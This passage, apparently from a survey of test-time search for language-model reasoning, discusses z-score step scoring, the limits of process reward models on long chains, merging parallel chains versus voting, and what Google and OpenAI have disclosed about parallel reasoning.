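The method calculates z-scores from nearby step scores, so it compares each new score with the recent level instead of a fixed cutoff. If recent steps average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a new score of 0.66 has a z-score of −3, which is a clear drop, although 0.66 might be a good score on another problem. Zhang and colleagues report better results than both ordinary step-scored beam search and methods without a scorer, across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes.

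Scores can fall without the reasoning getting worse. A long chain often contains a wrong attempt that the model later rejects. A scorer trained to judge correctness should give that attempt a low score, even if the model is likely to notice the error and the continuation value has therefore hardly changed. Most step scorers were trained on short, tidy solutions, where an error usually leads to a wrong answer. Searching over long chains also involves many choices far from the end, where Cinquin and colleagues found scores less reliable. Uncertainty-aware search had similar problems with reasoning models.

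*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score long reasoning chains that R1 and a Google reasoning model had written for 1,000 problems. The two models' average step scores overlapped heavily, though R1's were somewhat higher. The paper takes this as a sign that the scorer is poor at telling better chains from worse ones. This is weak evidence on its own, since two strong models may write chains of similar quality. A better test would compare the scores of right and wrong chains for the same problem.

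### Merging long chains

Majority voting is still the most widely used way to combine chains without a trained scorer, according to *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026). But merging the chains, as Venkatraman and colleagues do in their loop, can use thousands of tokens of reasoning that voting ignores.

*A2R* (2025) reports that when one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four chains and then merged them by reasoning over them again, the results were 75% better, in relative terms, than voting. Voting among four chains is a weak baseline, though, because on hard questions all four answers often differ. *HeavySkill* (2026) also finds that synthesizing parallel chains often beats voting, and that accuracy keeps improving with more chains.

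The length of the chains limits how many can be merged at once. Sixteen chains of R1's average length fill about 141,000 tokens, and *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that language models are worse at using long inputs full of distracting material. Merging four chains at a time keeps the input to about 35,000 tokens, but then no single merge can draw on all sixteen.

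### Parallel reasoning in commercial systems

AI companies now sell both longer chains and parallel reasoning, but they publish few details. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a model that uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning" to test several hypotheses at once. Google credits parallel reasoning for the 45.1% that its successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored on ARC-AGI-2. Google doesn't say in either description how many chains the system runs or how it combines them.

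OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the two approaches as separate settings. "Max" effort gives the model the most time to reason, and "ultra" mode uses subagents that work on parts of the task. AlgeriaTech reports that ultra mode runs four subagents by default and uses about four times as many tokens. Ultra mode raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%. That removes about 28% of the failures, but without a comparison with four independent attempts, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from coordination.

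OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI also sells a version of GPT-6 Astra called Astra Pro, but the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not explain how Astra Pro works.

| System | What the company has documented | What is only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | explores several hypotheses in parallel | voting, merging or scoring at the end |
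| GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | more time to reason | a single, longer chain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra mode | subagents | any gain over independent attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | a long chain with different strategies and corrections | any outside search |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | a separate version for some subscribers | parallel chains, as in the earlier GPT-5 Pro |

Some developers also train models to check their own proofs, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Such a model can check a proof that nobody has translated into Lean, but unlike Lean, it may accept an incorrect one.

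On some of the benchmarks in this section, an outside search can add little to current models. Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, where a vote over eight R1 chains scored 74.2%. Search can add more on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. The four-attempt figures measure coverage, so a user needs a reliable checker to get the full gain of 11 to 13 points.
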